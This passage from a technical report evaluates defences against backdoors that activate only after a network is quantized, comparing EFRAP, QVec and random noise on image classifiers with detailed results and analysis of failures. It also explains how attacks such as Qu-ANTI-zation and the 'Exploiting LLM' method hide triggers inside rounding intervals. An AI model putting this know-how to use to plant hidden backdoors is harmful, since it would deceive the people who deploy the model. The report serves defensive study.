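The expansion is accurate only for small weight changes. The attacker has trained the model to misclassify triggered inputs after changes of at most half a step, so an expansion around the full-precision weights could badly mispredict the loss on those inputs. EFRAP needs the expansion only for clean inputs, where the attacker also wants the loss to stay low after quantization. But the attacker trains for low clean loss only at full precision and under nearest rounding, and a flip moves a weight further than nearest rounding does. Assuming small changes is reasonable at 8 bits but weaker at 4 bits, where the steps are wider.

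Dropping the gradient is harder to justify. Li and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a weighted sum of four losses, one for each requirement described earlier. When training converges, the gradient of the sum is zero, but the gradient of the loss on clean inputs at full precision need not be, because the gradients of the other three losses can cancel it. The PQBackdoor network on CIFAR-10 may not even have converged, which Li and colleagues suggest as a reason for its low clean accuracy.

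The derivation also treats layers as independent. Attackers train all the layers together and include rounding in the training, so the errors in one layer may compensate for those in another. These interactions could be stronger than in an ordinary network, so there is little reason to trust the independence assumption.

Even in ordinary networks, outputs of the same layer interact. In the last layer, for instance, the effect of raising one class's score depends on the scores of the others. Nagel and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the outputs are strong and rely on the accuracy results to justify them. Those results come from clean networks, so they support the assumptions only indirectly here.

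Assuming a constant curvature cᵢ causes a problem specific to EFRAP, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the derivation, cᵢ makes no difference because each output has its own weights, and multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum. EFRAP adds a flip term that competes with the activation term, so the size of cᵢ affects the balance between them. Without cᵢ, flips can disturb an output that matters greatly for classification as much as one that hardly matters.

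These weaknesses matter less because the activation term also has a simpler justification. If every layer gives the same output as before on clean inputs, so does the whole network, whether or not its training converged and however its layers interact. When the outputs don't match exactly, the derivation is needed to show that a small squared change in a layer's output means a small loss of accuracy. For an attacked model, that has to be tested directly. Neither argument covers triggered inputs, so removing the backdoor depends on the flips themselves.

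### Working through the layers

EFRAP processes one layer at a time. For each layer it repeatedly takes a batch of 32 calibration inputs, computes the three losses and adjusts C. It then passes the inputs through the layer's original weights to get the inputs for the next layer.

This last step simplifies the search because each layer's problem depends only on the full-precision model. In principle, a defender could solve them all in parallel. However, the quantized model never receives exactly these inputs when it runs, because each of its layers receives the output of earlier quantized layers, including their errors.

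Seo and colleagues split the difference between a full-precision layer and its quantized version into two parts: the error that the layer itself adds, and the drift it inherits from earlier layers. Methods differ in which parts they measure, depending on the inputs they give to each version:

| Method | Input to the full-precision layer | Input to the quantized layer |
|---|---|---|
| EFRAP | From the full-precision model | From the full-precision model |
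| AdaRound, final version | From the full-precision model | From the quantized model |
| ReQOR | From the quantized model | From the quantized model |

EFRAP measures only each layer's own error, using inputs that don't come from the quantized model. AdaRound also counts the error passed on from earlier layers, so later layers can partly correct it. Like EFRAP, ReQOR measures only each layer's own error, but it uses the inputs that the quantized model produces. It then adds a correction to the layer's output without changing the rounding.

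When Nagel and colleagues switched from EFRAP's arrangement to inputs from the quantized model, the accuracy of their 4-bit ResNet-18 rose from 66.56% to 68.37%. Also comparing outputs after the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows a layer, raised it to 68.60%. The same changes might help EFRAP keep more clean accuracy, although its flip term could change how much they help.

Li and colleagues tried a different remedy. They preserved the output of a block of several layers instead of the output of each layer, which allows errors within a block to cancel. In a single test on ResNet-18 with PQBackdoor, this improved the CIFAR-10 result by about 0.3 percentage points.

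### What a defender needs to run it

EFRAP needs the full-precision weights, a step size for each layer and the 1% of unlabelled clean data, which is 1,000 pictures for Tiny ImageNet. Li and colleagues set both λ_A and λ_P to 1 and use Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet takes them about 7 minutes on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

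The calibration pictures may not have to come from the original training data. AdaRound, whose activation term is nearly identical to EFRAP's, kept ResNet-18 within 2 percentage points of full-precision accuracy with only 256 pictures. Using pictures from other photograph collections lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average. Nagel and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these results do not show whether EFRAP would still remove a backdoor under the same conditions.

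The 7 minutes cover 10,000 iterations per layer, which appears to be more than the method needs. Li and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell below 20% after about 200 iterations and that the results changed little after 1,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam usually moves a variable by at most about 0.001 per iteration, or about 0.2 over 200 iterations. The weights that had flipped by then were therefore mostly those whose C started within about 0.2 of the midpoint, meaning their truncation error was above 0.3s. Flipping weights from this group was apparently enough to disable most of the backdoor.

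The share of flipped weights varies between layers and models, from 1% to 40%. A layer near 40% must flip many weights that are not especially close to a midpoint. If rounding errors are evenly spread between 0 and 0.5s, flipping the 40% with the largest errors means flipping every weight with an error above 0.3s. Some weights cannot flip because clipping undoes the change. On a signed 4-bit grid, for example, a weight with W/s = 7.3 rounds down to 7, and if it is rounded up to 8 instead, it is clipped back to 7.

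A set of roundings is valid for only one grid. Changing the bit-width or the step size changes the fractional part of W/s for every weight, so the defender has to run the whole search again. Yang and colleagues criticize EFRAP for this dependence on a specific quantization mechanism. Repeating the search takes a few more minutes for a small image network, but a defender who releases the same model in several formats has to repeat it for each one. The user's software must also accept the chosen roundings, since a tool that rounds full-precision weights to the nearest value would restore the backdoor.

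## How well does error-guided rounding work, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In its original tests, EFRAP cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to a few per cent and also made the quantized models more accurate. Later tests by Yang and colleagues mostly confirm the protection but include three clear failures. They also suggest that the accuracy gain depends on how badly the attack damages the quantized model. When the damage is slight, EFRAP usually lowers clean accuracy by one to four percentage points.

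### The 2024 tests

Li and colleagues tested EFRAP against CompArtifact, Qu-ANTI-zation and PQBackdoor at 8 and 4 bits, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They rounded the activations to the same number of bits as the weights. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent.

| Attack | Bits | CIFAR-10, nearest rounding | CIFAR-10, EFRAP | Tiny ImageNet, nearest rounding | Tiny ImageNet, EFRAP |
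|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompArtifact | 8 | 88.59 / 99.87 | 91.52 / 1.13 | 56.33 / 99.75 | 56.99 / 0.50 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation | 8 | 91.72 / 99.16 | 93.27 / 0.99 | 54.64 / 99.25 | 55.46 / 4.25 |
| PQBackdoor | 8 | 85.16 / 99.11 | 86.52 / 2.38 | 55.90 / 96.84 | 58.47 / 0.86 |
| CompArtifact | 4 | 90.27 / 99.49 | 90.88 / 2.83 | 50.38 / 98.34 | 55.32 / 2.41 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation | 4 | 88.60 / 100.0 | 92.67 / 2.10 | 44.15 / 98.68 | 54.83 / 1.73 |
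| PQBackdoor | 4 | 81.31 / 96.74 | 85.16 / 2.33 | 46.96 / 96.37 | 57.54 / 0.62 |

On CIFAR-10, EFRAP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97–100% to 1–3%. In five of the six settings, the resulting ASR was lower than that of the same model at full precision. The exception was CompArtifact at 4 bits, where the ASR was 2.83% after EFRAP and 1.33% at full precision.

For AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, Li and colleagues report results against only one of the three attacks, Qu-ANTI-zation. In the 4-bit tests on CIFAR-10, EFRAP cut the attack success rate from at least 89% to below 1.5% on all three networks, and clean accuracy rose by between 3 and 8 points.

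Li and colleagues also replaced PQBackdoor's usual patch with triggers that warp the picture or change from one picture to the next. For these triggers, heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction centre on the main object after EFRAP. This is encouraging, but a few heat maps are much weaker evidence than a success rate over a whole test set.

### How other defences did on the same models

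Li and colleagues also tried five repair methods on the full-precision model before quantizing it. These methods used 5% of the clean data, or 2,500 labeled pictures on CIFAR-10, while EFRAP used 500 unlabeled ones.

Fine-pruning removes the units that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the rest. Mode connectivity repair searches along a path of models between the original and a fine-tuned copy. Neural attention distillation trains the original to imitate a fine-tuned copy. I-BAU searches for input changes that mislead the model and trains it to resist them.

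They compared EFRAP with three quantization methods too. These change the grid and leave the rounding rule alone. OMSE picks the grid with the smallest squared error, ACIQ calculates where to clip extreme values, and OCS splits channels with extreme values in two so that the grid can cover a narrower range. This table gives clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits:

| Defence | CompArtifact | Qu-ANTI-zation | PQBackdoor |
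|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90.59 / 1.72 | 93.86 / 3.09 | 85.29 / 98.97 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.20 / 99.86 | 91.21 / 99.08 | 86.00 / 92.60 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 91.80 / 1.42 | 92.33 / 2.90 | 85.34 / 78.14 |
| Neural attention distillation | 90.82 / 0.68 | 93.71 / 2.67 | 39.74 / 6.57 |
| I-BAU | 90.77 / 1.42 | 92.62 / 0.45 | 83.48 / 37.30 |
| OMSE | 89.59 / 99.78 | 92.69 / 94.01 | 85.55 / 89.69 |
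| ACIQ | 91.23 / 1.12 | 92.41 / 97.91 | 86.04 / 99.12 |
| OCS | 91.27 / 1.18 | 89.33 / 99.12 | 86.48 / 2.41 |
| EFRAP | 91.52 / 1.13 | 93.27 / 0.99 | 86.52 / 2.38 |

Four of the five repair methods work about as well as EFRAP against CompArtifact and Qu-ANTI-zation. None of the five is an adequate defense against PQBackdoor, because the only one that brings its attack success rate below 10% also cuts clean accuracy by more than half.

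Li and colleagues then tried repairing the quantized PQBackdoor models directly with the straight-through estimator. I-BAU worked better than before, reducing the attack success rate (ASR) to about 20% at both bit-widths, but the ASR was still above 93% after fine-tuning. They suggest that the estimator's gradients are too coarse, and that the attacker has already trained with the estimator, so repairing the quantized model pushes the weights in much the same direction as repairing the original.

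EFRAP is notably consistent, but it does not win every comparison. On Tiny ImageNet with 8-bit Qu-ANTI-zation, mode connectivity repair gave 57.05% accuracy and an ASR of 0.45%, both better than EFRAP's results. Repair methods have also continued to develop since 2024. In *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang (2026) claims to stop both ordinary and quantization-conditioned backdoors.

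OCS and ACIQ change the step size, which makes many weights round the other way without any search. This was enough to match EFRAP against 8-bit CompArtifact, and OCS also matched it against 8-bit PQBackdoor. EFRAP's success in those two settings is therefore weak evidence that it flips the right weights.

Qu-ANTI-zation is a harder test. All three grid methods left its ASR at 94% or more at 8 bits. The 4-bit settings are harder still, because none of the three methods brought the ASR on CIFAR-10 below 27%, and OCS cut clean accuracy to about 40%.

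### One score for accuracy and protection

Li and colleagues rank the defences with a score of their own, the defence trade-off metric (DTM). It adds the clean accuracy after the defence to the drop in ASR, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

DTM = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × (ASR before − ASR after)

They set w to 0.5, which makes the score a plain average. For EFRAP against 8-bit CompArtifact on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell by 99.87 − 1.13 = 98.74 points, so the score is

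(91.52 + 98.74) / 2 = 95.13

Mode connectivity repair also scores 95.13 in this setting, with slightly higher accuracy and a slightly higher ASR.

The equal weighting counts a point of accuracy the same as a point of ASR, so a defence that ruins the model can score higher than no defence. Against 4-bit PQBackdoor on Tiny ImageNet, OCS left the network with 1.12% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5%. That network almost never picks the attacker's class, so its ASR is 0.01% and its score is 48.74. The undefended network scores only 23.48, although it classifies 47% of clean pictures correctly.

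Giving accuracy more weight would reverse that ranking only if w were below about 0.32. A defender would do better to set a minimum accuracy first, then compare the ASR of the defences that reach it. EFRAP's scores are not misleading in this way, because both numbers behind them are good.

### What each part of the method contributes

Flipping weights without protecting the layer outputs removes the backdoor but can wreck the model. Li and colleagues showed this by adding the three losses one at a time, using PQBackdoor on CIFAR-10:

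| Losses used | 4-bit accuracy / ASR | 8-bit accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (nearest rounding) | 81.31 / 96.74 | 85.16 / 99.11 |
| Flip term | 51.47 / 5.73 | 83.17 / 1.41 |
| Flip and activation terms | 84.36 / 1.68 | 86.15 / 2.03 |
| Flip and activation terms, with penalty | 85.16 / 2.33 | 86.52 / 2.38 |

On its own, the flip term lowers accuracy by 30 points at 4 bits but only 2 at 8 bits. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller errors at 8 bits, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If the errors are evenly spread, flipping every weight multiplies the average squared error by seven. But 8-bit steps are a sixteenth as wide as 4-bit steps over the same range, so squared errors are 256 times smaller. An 8-bit network with every weight flipped therefore has about 1/37 the squared error of a 4-bit network with ordinary nearest rounding.

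At 4 bits, adding the activation term raises accuracy from 51.47% to 84.36% and lowers the ASR from 5.73% to 1.68%. The lower ASR probably reflects better classification in general. At 51.47% accuracy, the network misclassifies 48.53% of pictures, and if these errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, 5.4% of pictures land in the target class without any backdoor. At 84.36% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.7%. Both figures are close to the measured ASR, so the flip term had apparently already disabled the backdoor, and the activation term restored accuracy.

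The penalty changes little at either bit-width. Li and colleagues keep it because it makes the optimization more stable.

Neither version of this experiment includes the activation term without the flip term. That combination would be very close to AdaRound, which predates EFRAP by four years. The results therefore show that the flip term can remove the backdoor, but not that it is needed. The ablation without error weighting, described earlier, doesn't settle this either, because it kept an incentive to flip every weight.

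*Quantization Blindspots* lists AdaRound and two well-known related methods, BRECQ and GPTQ, among those that need no retraining. BRECQ preserves the output of whole blocks of layers, and GPTQ is specialized for large language models. Published tests of any of the three against these image backdoors are hard to find. Li and colleagues followed Hong and colleagues in comparing against OMSE, OCS and ACIQ, none of which chooses a rounding direction for each weight.

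The activation term alone might well work at 4 bits. The attacker trains the network's final predictions to survive nearest rounding, but has no reason to preserve each layer's output. Nearest rounding can therefore change those outputs considerably, and a search that restores them would have to round many weights the other way, which could also break the backdoor.

This is less likely at 8 bits, because nearest rounding already keeps each layer's output close to the original, so the search can improve little. The missing test would take a few minutes per model. If preserving activations turned out to be enough, defenders could use existing quantization software without the flip term.

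### Three failures in the 2026 tests

Yang and colleagues tested EFRAP again while evaluating their own defence, QVec. They used ResNet-18, VGG13 and MobileNetV2 with two attacks. One was Qu-ANTI-zation. The other, which they call "Exploiting LLM", is an image version of an attack that Egashira and colleagues developed for language models in 2024. Without a defence, the ASR was above 90% in every setting. The table gives the ASR after EFRAP, in per cent:

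| Network and dataset | Exploiting LLM, 8-bit | Exploiting LLM, 4-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 23.90 | 0.65 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 2.52 | 47.48 | 0.81 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 5.42 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.34 | 2.32 | 6.81 | 2.85 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 4.21 | 38.62 | 1.83 | 2.39 |

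EFRAP reduced the attack success rate to below 7% in 17 of the 20 settings. Two of the three failures involve 8-bit Qu-ANTI-zation on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues write that EFRAP is inconsistent against this attack "particularly under 4-bit settings", but in their VGG13 results it did worse at 8 bits than at 4.

Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18 result of 23.90% conflicts with the 0.99% that Li and colleagues reported for the same network, dataset, attack and bit-width. Yang and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune EFRAP carefully, and their attacked models came from different training runs. Their figures are all averages over at least three runs, so an average of 47.48% could mean that EFRAP partly worked on every model or that it failed completely on some and succeeded on others. In the second case, a user with a single model could get no protection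 at all.

EFRAP may flip too few weights at 8 bits. At that precision, the flip term starts out weaker than the penalty for almost every weight, and the activation term has little to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because EFRAP did well at 8 bits against the other attack.

These two settings were also difficult for layer-wise activation correction (LAC), a defence that corrects shifts in each layer's activations. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed LAC in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, LAC left an ASR of about 9% on ResNet-18 and 10% on VGG13. These rates are much lower than EFRAP's, but clearly higher than LAC's in most other settings.

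Yang and colleagues compared EFRAP with adding random noise of several strengths to the weights before nearest rounding. In the two cases where EFRAP failed against Qu-ANTI-zation, the noise strength they judged best left an ASR of 25.61% on ResNet-18 and 46.87% on VGG13. These rates are almost the same as EFRAP's, so choosing the roundings carefully had no visible advantage there over random noise. EFRAP had a large advantage at 4 bits. On ResNet-18, it reduced the ASR of Qu-ANTI-zation to 0.65%, while noise left it above 96% at every strength they tried.

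The third failure is worse for the user. On MobileNetV2 with Tiny ImageNet, 4-bit EFRAP left the Exploiting LLM attack with an ASR of 38.62% and cut clean accuracy from 32.58% to 19.52%. With 200 classes, ordinary mistakes would put fewer than 1% of pictures in the target class, so much of the backdoor must still be active. LAC did almost as badly, with 20.40% accuracy and an ASR of 36.74%.

Quantization to 4 bits had already badly damaged this network, and EFRAP has to preserve layer outputs using the same coarse grid. But the coarse grid alone does not make EFRAP fail, since EFRAP raised accuracy by 11 points on the same type of network when the attack was Qu-ANTI-zation.

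### Why does accuracy often rise?

In all twelve of the main 2024 settings, EFRAP produced a more accurate model than nearest rounding did, even though every flip adds rounding error. The largest gain was almost 11 points, on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits.

The weak baseline explains much of EFRAP's surprising accuracy gain over nearest rounding. The nearest-rounded models in this comparison contain an active backdoor and have often lost a lot of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, the accuracy of a model attacked with Qu-ANTI-zation drops from 55.82% at full precision to 44.15% when rounded to 4 bits. EFRAP reaches 54.83%, which is 10.68 points above the nearest-rounded model but 0.99 points below the full-precision one.

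A user who checked the released model before quantizing it would care more about the second comparison. At 8 bits, EFRAP's accuracy stays within 0.4 points of full precision in all six settings. At 4 bits, it drops by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor uses some of a quantized model's limited capacity, so removing the backdoor frees capacity for ordinary classification. They point out that mode connectivity repair can also raise accuracy. But that method also trains on labelled pictures, which can improve a model by itself. On Tiny ImageNet with 8-bit CompArtifact, the repaired model reached 58.36%, higher than the attacked model's 57.09% at full precision.

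Another explanation is that activation-preserving rounding beats nearest rounding on any model, as Nagel and colleagues found for clean networks at 4 bits. The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a check on both ideas, because they include the same networks under two attacks. This table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy EFRAP gained or lost relative to nearest rounding:

| Network and dataset | Exploiting LLM, 8-bit | Exploiting LLM, 4-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit |
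|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.92 | −0.90 | +2.96 | +0.57 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −1.36 | −2.77 | +3.00 | +4.02 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | −1.33 | −4.04 | +1.84 | +17.17 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | −1.87 | −1.98 | +0.77 | +0.41 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | +0.37 | −13.06 | +0.32 | +11.02 |

EFRAP raised accuracy in every Qu-ANTI-zation setting and lowered it in nine of the ten Exploiting LLM settings. The one exception may come from a misprint, because Yang and colleagues give the undefended model's accuracy in that setting as 46.69% in one table and 49.69% in another. If the higher figure is correct, EFRAP lowered accuracy there too.

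The capacity explanation doesn't fit this pattern well. The Exploiting LLM backdoors had an ASR of about 97%, so they should also have used up capacity, but removing them did not improve accuracy. A general advantage for activation-preserving rounding doesn't fit either, because it should have appeared under both attacks.

A simpler explanation is that some attacks damage the model that nearest rounding produces, and moving away from that model undoes part of the damage. On VGG13 at 8 bits, nearest rounding gave 88.35% accuracy under Qu-ANTI-zation and 92.94% under Exploiting LLM. Random noise raised the Qu-ANTI-zation figure to 91.46%, slightly more than EFRAP did, even though noise does nothing to preserve the layer outputs. The Exploiting LLM models had less damage to undo after nearest rounding, so the accuracy lost to the flips became visible.

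The better-trained PQBackdoor model in Li and colleagues' supplement fits this account at 8 bits. Nearest rounding lowered its accuracy only from 93.02% to 92.49%, while EFRAP lowered it to 90.49%. EFRAP cut the ASR from 97.43% to 7.28%, a weaker result than in the main tests. It is unclear how much of the backdoor remained, because the supplement gives this model's full-precision ASR as both 9.20% and 3.20%. At 4 bits, EFRAP left accuracy unchanged at 89.80% and cut the ASR to 0.64%. The step sizes would suggest a larger accuracy loss at 4 bits than at 8, so some of the difference may be noise between runs.

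For most users, accuracy loss on a model with no backdoor matters most, but neither group tabulates EFRAP's accuracy on such models. The Exploiting LLM results are probably the closest substitute, because nearest rounding does comparatively little harm to most of those models. EFRAP lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points in eight of those ten settings.

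## Can simpler changes to the weights do the same job?

EFRAP searches each layer for weights to flip. Methods that need less computation also flip weights, some deliberately and some as a side effect. On image classifiers at 8 bits, flipping every weight with a large enough rounding error removed backdoors more reliably than EFRAP did. At 4 bits, EFRAP usually removed more of the backdoor.

### How QVec works

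QVec, the defence by Yang and colleagues, uses task arithmetic. When someone fine-tunes a model on a new task, the new weights minus the old ones are called a task vector. Adding this vector to the old model tends to add the new behaviour, and subtracting it tends to remove that behaviour. QVec treats quantization as a fine-tuning step that adds the backdoor, so the task vector is the rounding shift δ = Q(W) − W.

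The defender quantizes the model once to find δ, replaces the weights with W′ = W − αδ, and quantizes again. The method needs no training, only a small validation set for choosing α, which sets the strength of the correction.

Here are the three weights from the first section again, with s = 0.1 and α = 0.5:

| Weight W | Shift δ | Corrected weight W′ | Stored value without QVec | Stored value with QVec |
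|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.355 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.146 | 0.046 | −0.169 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

QVec's correction moves all three weights, but it flips the stored value of only the last one, which had the largest rounding error.

### QVec as a flipping rule

For α below 2, QVec flips exactly the weights whose error e exceeds s / (2(1 + α)), the threshold derived earlier. That derivation is this report's own; Yang and colleagues describe QVec as a direction in weight space and do not work out which roundings it changes. At α = 0.5 the threshold is s/3, and QVec flips one third of the weights if the errors are evenly spread. The average squared rounding error is then two thirds larger than under nearest rounding.

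The derivation assumes that the grid stays the same when the tool quantizes W′. This holds exactly for tools that scale the grid so that the largest weight in a layer falls on the last grid value. That weight has no rounding error, so QVec does not move it, and for α up to 1 no other weight can exceed it. Other ways of setting the scale may shift the grid slightly and change a few more roundings.

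QVec is therefore a form of error-guided flipping. A defender could produce the same quantized model without using task vectors, by flipping every weight whose error exceeds the threshold. Li and colleagues did almost this in an early experiment, where they flipped the 10% of weights with the largest errors, which corresponds to an α of about 0.11.

Yang and colleagues justify the correction differently, as a way to bring the model closer to its own quantized version, but the formula mostly moves the two further apart. With evenly spread errors and α = 0.5, the average squared distance between W′ and Q(W′) is 25% larger than that between W and Q(W).

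QVec lacks EFRAP's activation term. If the second weight in the earlier two-weight layer, with a step size of 1, were 1.70 instead of 1.55, its error would be 0.30, just under the threshold of one third. QVec at α = 0.5 would then flip only the first weight and store 1 and 2. The backdoor would stay off, but the output on the clean input would rise from 2.15 to 3. EFRAP's activation term would favour flipping both weights or neither, since either choice gives an output of 2.

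QVec does have a practical advantage over EFRAP. Its corrected weights W′ are an ordinary full-precision model, so a tool that only does nearest rounding will carry out the flips, whereas EFRAP needs a tool that accepts its chosen roundings. But the corrected weights work only for the grid they were made for. At α = 0.5, a correction for an 8-bit grid moves each weight by at most a quarter of an 8-bit step. That is about 1/64 of a 4-bit step over the same range, enough to flip at most about 3% of the weights at 4 bits. As with EFRAP, a defender has to repeat the procedure for each format, although each run takes little compute.

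### How QVec performs on image classifiers

To limit the damage to accuracy, Yang and colleagues set a tolerance τ. A value of α is acceptable only if the corrected model keeps at least a share τ of its previous accuracy on the validation set, both at full precision and after quantization. They tested τ = 0.95 and the stricter τ = 0.98 on the same attacked networks as in their tests of EFRAP. Both tables give clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, starting with 8 bits:

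| Network and dataset | Exploiting LLM, τ = 0.95 | Exploiting LLM, τ = 0.98 | Qu-ANTI-zation, τ = 0.95 | Qu-ANTI-zation, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.32 / 0.50 | 93.32 / 0.50 | 88.83 / 0.14 | 91.52 / 0.43 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 89.89 / 0.08 | 90.51 / 0.12 | 88.15 / 0.26 | 90.58 / 0.37 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 90.55 / 0.14 | 91.06 / 0.21 | 89.01 / 5.18 | 90.26 / 5.21 |
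| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 58.95 / 0.04 | 59.11 / 0.05 | 56.64 / 1.48 | 58.39 / 1.54 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 45.96 / 0.74 | 47.55 / 0.23 | 47.48 / 0.27 | 48.32 / 1.53 |

These are the results at 4 bits:

| Network and dataset | Exploiting LLM, τ = 0.95 | Exploiting LLM, τ = 0.98 | Qu-ANTI-zation, τ = 0.95 | Qu-ANTI-zation, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.79 / 1.19 | 92.48 / 0.71 | 88.34 / 1.79 | 91.40 / 1.74 |
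| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 89.82 / 1.02 | 91.46 / 0.87 | 85.06 / 8.27 | 88.03 / 10.14 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 87.53 / 9.30 | 90.94 / 18.20 | 79.60 / 11.07 | 82.17 / 14.30 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.95 / 10.03 | no acceptable α | 55.06 / 1.30 | 56.75 / 1.91 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 30.98 / 12.86 | 32.43 / 1.69 | 35.98 / 1.49 | 36.63 / 1.38 |

At 8 bits, QVec left a lower ASR than EFRAP under either tolerance in nine of the ten settings, including the two where EFRAP had failed against Qu-ANTI-zation. With τ = 0.98, QVec's accuracy ranged from 2.6 points below EFRAP's to 2.0 points above.

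At 4 bits, EFRAP left a lower ASR than QVec with τ = 0.95 in six of ten settings, and QVec left an ASR of 8% to 13% in half of them. One exception was MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet under the Exploiting LLM attack, where EFRAP ruined the network's accuracy without removing the backdoor. QVec with τ = 0.98 preserved accuracy there and cut the ASR to 1.69%.

The difference between bit-widths makes sense if QVec is a flipping rule. At 8 bits, each flip reduces accuracy so little that a defender can flip many weights without checking their joint effect, whereas EFRAP may flip too few. At 4 bits, each flip moves a weight much further, so the accuracy limit can rule out large values of α before enough weights have flipped, and protecting the layer outputs matters more.

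On ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits, no α met the stricter tolerance, so QVec fell back to α = 0, which is plain nearest rounding. The attack success rate was then 96.60%. A defender would have to treat that outcome as a failure and not deploy the model.

The tolerance isn't a guarantee either, since the reported accuracy is below the limit in eight of the 39 results. For example, ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet kept 96.9% of its 8-bit accuracy against Qu-ANTI-zation under the 98% rule. The defender applies the rule to a validation set, so test accuracy can fall somewhat short.

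### Can a defender choose α without the trigger?

The last step of the published algorithm picks, among the acceptable values of α, the one with the lowest ASR. Measuring ASR requires triggered inputs, but Yang and colleagues assume that the defender has neither the trigger nor the attacker's objective. Elsewhere they say to measure ASR "if attack samples are available". A defender without them cannot carry out the last step as written.

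If the experimenters used the real trigger to choose α, they tuned QVec with information that EFRAP did not use, so QVec's figures are a best case.

The tables suggest that the experiments did not always follow the algorithm. Loosening the tolerance from 0.98 to 0.95 can only add acceptable values of α, so the lowest available attack success rate (ASR) cannot rise. Yet the reported ASR rises in six of the 19 settings that have results for both tolerances. Variation between runs could explain most of these increases, but it is unlikely to explain the one from 1.69% to 12.86% on MobileNetV2 with Tiny ImageNet.

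Accuracy was never higher under the looser tolerance. This pattern would fit a simpler rule of taking the largest α that passes the accuracy test. Yang and colleagues do not state this rule, but a defender could use it because it needs no trigger. It would tend to use up the permitted loss of accuracy even on a model with no backdoor. The jump to 12.86% also suggests that more flipping is not always safer. A fair test would fix the rule for choosing α before measuring ASR.

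### Random noise flips large errors too

Yang and colleagues compared EFRAP with adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the weights. Although the noise is random, it mostly changes the rounding direction of weights with large rounding errors, because these are closest to the midpoint between two quantization levels.

Suppose the grid spacing is s = 0.01 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.001. A weight 0.0001 from the midpoint between two grid values flips about 46% of the time, and a weight 0.002 away flips about 2% of the time. A weight exactly on a grid value is five standard deviations from either midpoint and almost never flips. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the noise flips about 8% of all weights.

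Noise is less dependable than QVec because it flips even the weights closest to a midpoint only about half the time. Its effect also varies widely between layers. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, an 8-bit step is about 0.004, and noise of 0.001 flips roughly a fifth of the weights. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.05, the same noise is two and a half steps wide and scrambles the weights. QVec adjusts to each layer because δ is never more than half a step, except for clipped weights.

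The results depend heavily on the noise level, as these 8-bit figures for ResNet-18 show (clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent):

| Attack and dataset | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting LLM, CIFAR-10 | 94.06 / 7.92 | 93.99 / 6.77 | 89.45 / 43.07 |
| Exploiting LLM, Tiny ImageNet | 62.06 / 51.50 | 61.91 / 28.00 | 45.54 / 34.55 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation, CIFAR-10 | 90.73 / 98.18 | 92.21 / 65.32 | 92.23 / 25.61 |
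| Qu-ANTI-zation, Tiny ImageNet | 58.92 / 98.84 | 59.21 / 4.86 | 3.28 / 96.32 |

The best level against Qu-ANTI-zation on CIFAR-10 is 0.01, but that level ruins the accuracy of the network trained on Tiny ImageNet. A defender without the trigger could rule out the levels that ruin accuracy but could not tell which of the others had stopped the backdoor.

At 4 bits, the same noise flips about a sixteenth as many weights as at 8 bits. Qu-ANTI-zation's attack success rate stayed above 74% at every noise level on every network except one, whose accuracy the noise had cut to 3%.

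The Exploiting LLM attack was much easier to disturb at 8 bits, possibly because of how it hides the backdoor. The attacker first trains a backdoored model, then repairs its full-precision behaviour while keeping each weight inside the interval that rounds to the same stored value. A weight pushed as far as the repair allows stops at the edge of this interval, which is a midpoint between grid values. Even tiny noise would flip its rounding about half the time, and QVec would flip it at almost any α. At 4 bits the intervals are wider, so fewer weights should reach the edge, and noise of 0.0001 left an ASR of at least 84%. If this explanation is right, flipping weights with large rounding errors works particularly well against this attack, and its success here is weaker evidence that it would work against others.

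### Preserving activations without asking for flips

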